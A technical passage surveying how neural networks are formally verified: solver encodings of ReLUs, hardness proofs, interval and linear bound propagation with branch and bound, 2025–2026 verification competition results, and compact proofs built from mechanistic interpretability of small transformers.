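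A SAT solver assigns true or false to one variable, derives what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction so that they never repeat it. In the Life query, four live neighbours make a mistake impossible, because *x* is at least 8, *y* is 0, and the rule also gives a dead cell. The other five cells can have any values, so the solver can rule out 32 neighbourhoods at once.

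An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver adds a procedure for arithmetic, so the conditions can include inequalities such as *y* > 0.5. This works well for ReLUs because each one is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once the solver has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. Four ReLUs have 16 combinations of states, but only five can occur here, because the ReLUs turn on one after another as *x* passes 4, 5, 7 and 8. In the five ranges, *y* is 0, *x* − 4, 1, 8 − *x* and 0. Comparing these formulas with the rule shows no mistakes, so checking five cases replaces 512 runs.

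Solvers for integer programming can make the same choice. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that gives each ReLU a switch *z*, which must be 0 or 1. Let *v* be the number entering the ReLU, *r* its output and *M* a number at least as large as |*v*| can ever be. The conditions are

*v* = *r* − *s*, *r* ≥ 0, *s* ≥ 0, *r* ≤ *M*(1 − *z*), *s* ≤ *Mz*.

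If *z* is 0, then *s* must be 0 and the output *r* equals *v*. If *z* is 1, the output is 0 and *v* cannot be positive.

Binarised networks are a natural match for SAT solvers. In a fully binarised network, all weights and internal signals are +1 or −1, so a neuron only counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights. A neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs +1 when at least two of its inputs *a*, *b* and *c* agree. If +1 means true, this is the formula

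(*a* and not *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (*c* and not *b*).

Such formulas describe the network exactly, without rounding, but a large network needs very many of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 45 queries about binarised networks for traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. Each query tests whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer. The best tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any image safe. The leading tools were general verifiers, so these results are weak evidence of how a dedicated SAT encoding would have performed.

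### Why the worst case stays exponential

No known solver is fast on every network, because a network can encode any logical formula. Take the condition "*A* or not *B* or *C*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(*B* − *A* − *C*)

is 0 when the condition fails (*A* = 0, *B* = 1, *C* = 0) and 1 in the other seven cases. A network can add up one such expression for each of *m* conditions, and its output is *m* exactly when all of them hold. Proving that the output never reaches *m* therefore means proving that no values of the variables satisfy all the conditions. With three terms per condition, this is the 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case.

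Sälzer and Lange use this kind of construction to prove that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. They were repairing a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, which treated the counterexample itself as the solution to check. The inputs in these theorems are real numbers, and the 2017 proof did not show that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. The repaired proof uses the on-or-off state of each ReLU instead. With *k* ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, and in the worst case a solver may have to try a large share of them. The problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

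*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is also NP-complete for deep networks that are only four neurons wide and take a single number between 0 and 1. The proof encodes *n* true-or-false values as base-4 digits of that number, each either 1 or 3, so 30 digits can represent more than a billion combinations. Networks one neuron wide are easy to verify, but the complexity for widths two and three remains an open question for arbitrary inputs.

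Bournez and colleagues also study how hard it is to count the encoded inputs on which a network outputs zero. At width three, this is among the hardest counting problems of its kind, which are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Computing exact accuracy also requires counting the network's mistakes. Enumeration gives this count automatically, but finding one mistake with a solver does not reveal how many there are.

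*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs to the network. Those inputs are real numbers, so enumeration here means going through the regions in which the network is linear.

These theorems are about the hardest cases, and solvers often do much better. In the 2026 competition, 100 queries encoded random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Four tools answered all of them correctly within time limits that totalled 2.8 hours. Running a 100-variable network on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

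### Sending a whole set of inputs through the network

Bound propagation calculates bounds on a network's outputs for a set of inputs in one pass. The simplest version keeps an interval for each number in the calculation. If the centre of a Life neighbourhood and six of its neighbours are dead, and the other two neighbours can be in either state, then *x* lies between 0 and 4, all four ReLUs return 0, and *y* is 0. One pass therefore proves that the centre stays dead in all four possible neighbourhoods.

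Now suppose the centre is dead, five particular neighbours are alive and the other three can be in either state. The centre again stays dead in every case, but the intervals do not prove it.

| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 16 |
| ReLU(*x* − 4) | 6 | 12 |
| ReLU(*x* − 5) | 5 | 11 |
| ReLU(*x* − 7) | 3 | 9 |
| ReLU(*x* − 8) | 2 | 8 |
| *y* | −12 | 12 |

The upper limit for *y* is 12 − 5 − 3 + 8 = 12. To reach it, *x* would have to be 16 in the two terms that the network adds and 10 in the two that it subtracts. This is impossible because all four terms depend on the same *x*, but the intervals do not include that constraint. The true value of *y* is 0 in all eight neighbourhoods, but because the threshold of 0.5 lies between −12 and 12, the verifier can only report "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

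Better methods keep formulas instead of intervals alone. When *x* is between 10 and 16, all four ReLUs are on, so *y* is exactly (*x* − 4) − (*x* − 5) − (*x* − 7) + (*x* − 8) = 0. If a ReLU could be either on or off, no single linear formula fits, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For an input *v* between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(*v*) lies between 0 and (*v* + 1)/2. At *v* = 0, the upper line is 0.5 too high. Later layers can magnify such errors, and in a deep network the final bounds may be too wide to show whether the network is correct.

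A verifier that returns "unknown" can split the problem in two and try each half, either by fixing a cell as dead or alive or by fixing a ReLU as on or off. This is called branch and bound, and with enough time it can settle the question exactly. Suppose a verifier for the hand-built network fixes the centre first, then one neighbour at a time, and stops splitting once all the remaining neighbourhoods have the same answer. It needs 589 bound calculations, more than the 512 runs of a full check. Splitting is worthwhile on larger domains, where one calculation can cover more inputs than any computer could run. The time it takes also depends heavily on the network, as the ReluVal timings for aircraft networks showed.

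### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual neural network verification competition gives a good picture of what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026. For many of the queries, a tool must determine whether any small change to a given input can alter a network's answer. Proving that none can is a much weaker result than proving the network correct on the whole domain.

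The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues also call it the state of the art in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). The tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. NeuralSAT, which is built like an SMT solver, came fourth.

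The ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how much splitting matters. Each has 300 ReLUs, and early verification attempts took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. In 2026, the three leading tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of these properties. Its bounds were too loose to prove the other 85.

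Whether a query is hard doesn't depend only on the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, but settled only 38 of 60 queries about much smaller networks that the organisers had chosen for their difficulty.

A verifier's proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, and the competition's organisers do this. Proofs are harder to check, so the organisers accept one unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 queries about small image transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200, and no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images with counterexamples that were easy to find, so the scores cannot show whether the extra proofs are sound. The organisers want to eventually require checkable proofs from tools.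 Even a bug-free verifier can be wrong about the deployed network if it ignores rounding.

### Proofs based on how a network works

A general verifier uses the same method on every network, but someone who has worked out what a particular network does may be able to prove more with less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. These transformers have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 of them from different random starting weights.

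The networks' attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the networks then copy whatever they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so for the input 9, 12, 10, 11, the 12 gets about 71% of the attention. Inputs with several numbers just below the largest are harder because those numbers together get more of the weight.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They proved separately that this minimum never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

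| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Inputs left without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | none |
| Proof using the network's structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | about 790,000 |
| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | about 5 million |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It checks only simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on all the simple sequences made from the same numbers, with the same largest and last number. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. The proven bound is lower than the true accuracy partly because the network gets some sequences right even though it gets one of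 the related simple sequences wrong.

The shorter proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts contribute 0 and 5 for one input and 5 and 0 for another. Their sum is 5 for both inputs, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The intervals for the Life network were too wide for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving most of the shared variation into one part before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

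Approximation errors cause further losses. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the error bound would then have to allow for all the small errors combining in the worst possible way. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to extending the method.

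Brute force is still practical for this task, since 2⁴⁷ operations take about 14 seconds at ten trillion operations a second. But the researchers chose four numbers because that was the longest input they could feasibly enumerate. By their formulas for the computation required, a fifth number would multiply the work of brute force by 80 and that of the 95.3% proof by only about 1.6.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a smaller domain. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, which form the group S₅. The networks received two reorderings and had to output the result of doing one after the other, so there were 120² = 14,400 inputs.

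Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric enough that its margin is the same on every input, so one run is enough to find it. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right. The proof that distant cells cannot change a transformer's answer in Life used the same kind of comparison.

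The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed 0%, and the average across all 100 was 50.4%. Brute force measured an average accuracy of 100%, so the low guarantees came from the proof, not from wrong answers by the networks. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. Of all 100 networks, 55 showed neither of the two deviations they identified, and the guarantee for those averaged 91.7%.

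On domains this small, compact proofs are more useful for testing explanations than for verifying networks, since enumeration gives the exact accuracy in about two seconds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use and notes that shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds.

Researchers have since tried to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's internal numbers at many layers as combinations of shared features. The paper applies this method to a small language model that writes children's stories. The bounds are informative for a single layer but still too loose to guarantee anything for the whole model. Much of the error comes from interactions between features, because a proof that treats each feature separately has to assume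 the worst case for them.

Other researchers use estimates instead of worst-case guarantees. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates the average loss of wide, untrained networks from their weights more efficiently than random sampling does. Such an estimate can be useful when mistakes are rare, but it cannot show that there are none.

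### Cost, exactness and required knowledge

Enumeration needs no access to the weights, and the specification can be any program that returns the right answer. Solvers and bound propagation need all the weights and a specification written as mathematical conditions. Such conditions are easy to write for Life but impossible to write for "this photograph shows a cat". Compact proofs also need someone to understand the particular network. This can lead to an exact proof if the network has a clean design, as with the maze network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified with 80 checks. The trained networks above were messier, so their proofs lost accuracy.

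| Method | Cost | What it establishes | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | One run per input | Exact accuracy and every mistake | How to run the network |
| Solver, or bounds with splitting | Often far less than enumeration, but exponential in the worst case | Full correctness or one mistake, if it finishes | All the weights |
| Bounds without splitting | Roughly a few runs for each set of inputs | Correctness on the set, or "unknown" | All the weights |
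| Compact proof | From a third of the cost of enumeration to less than a millionth in the two studies | A minimum accuracy, which may be far too low | All the weights and how the network uses them |
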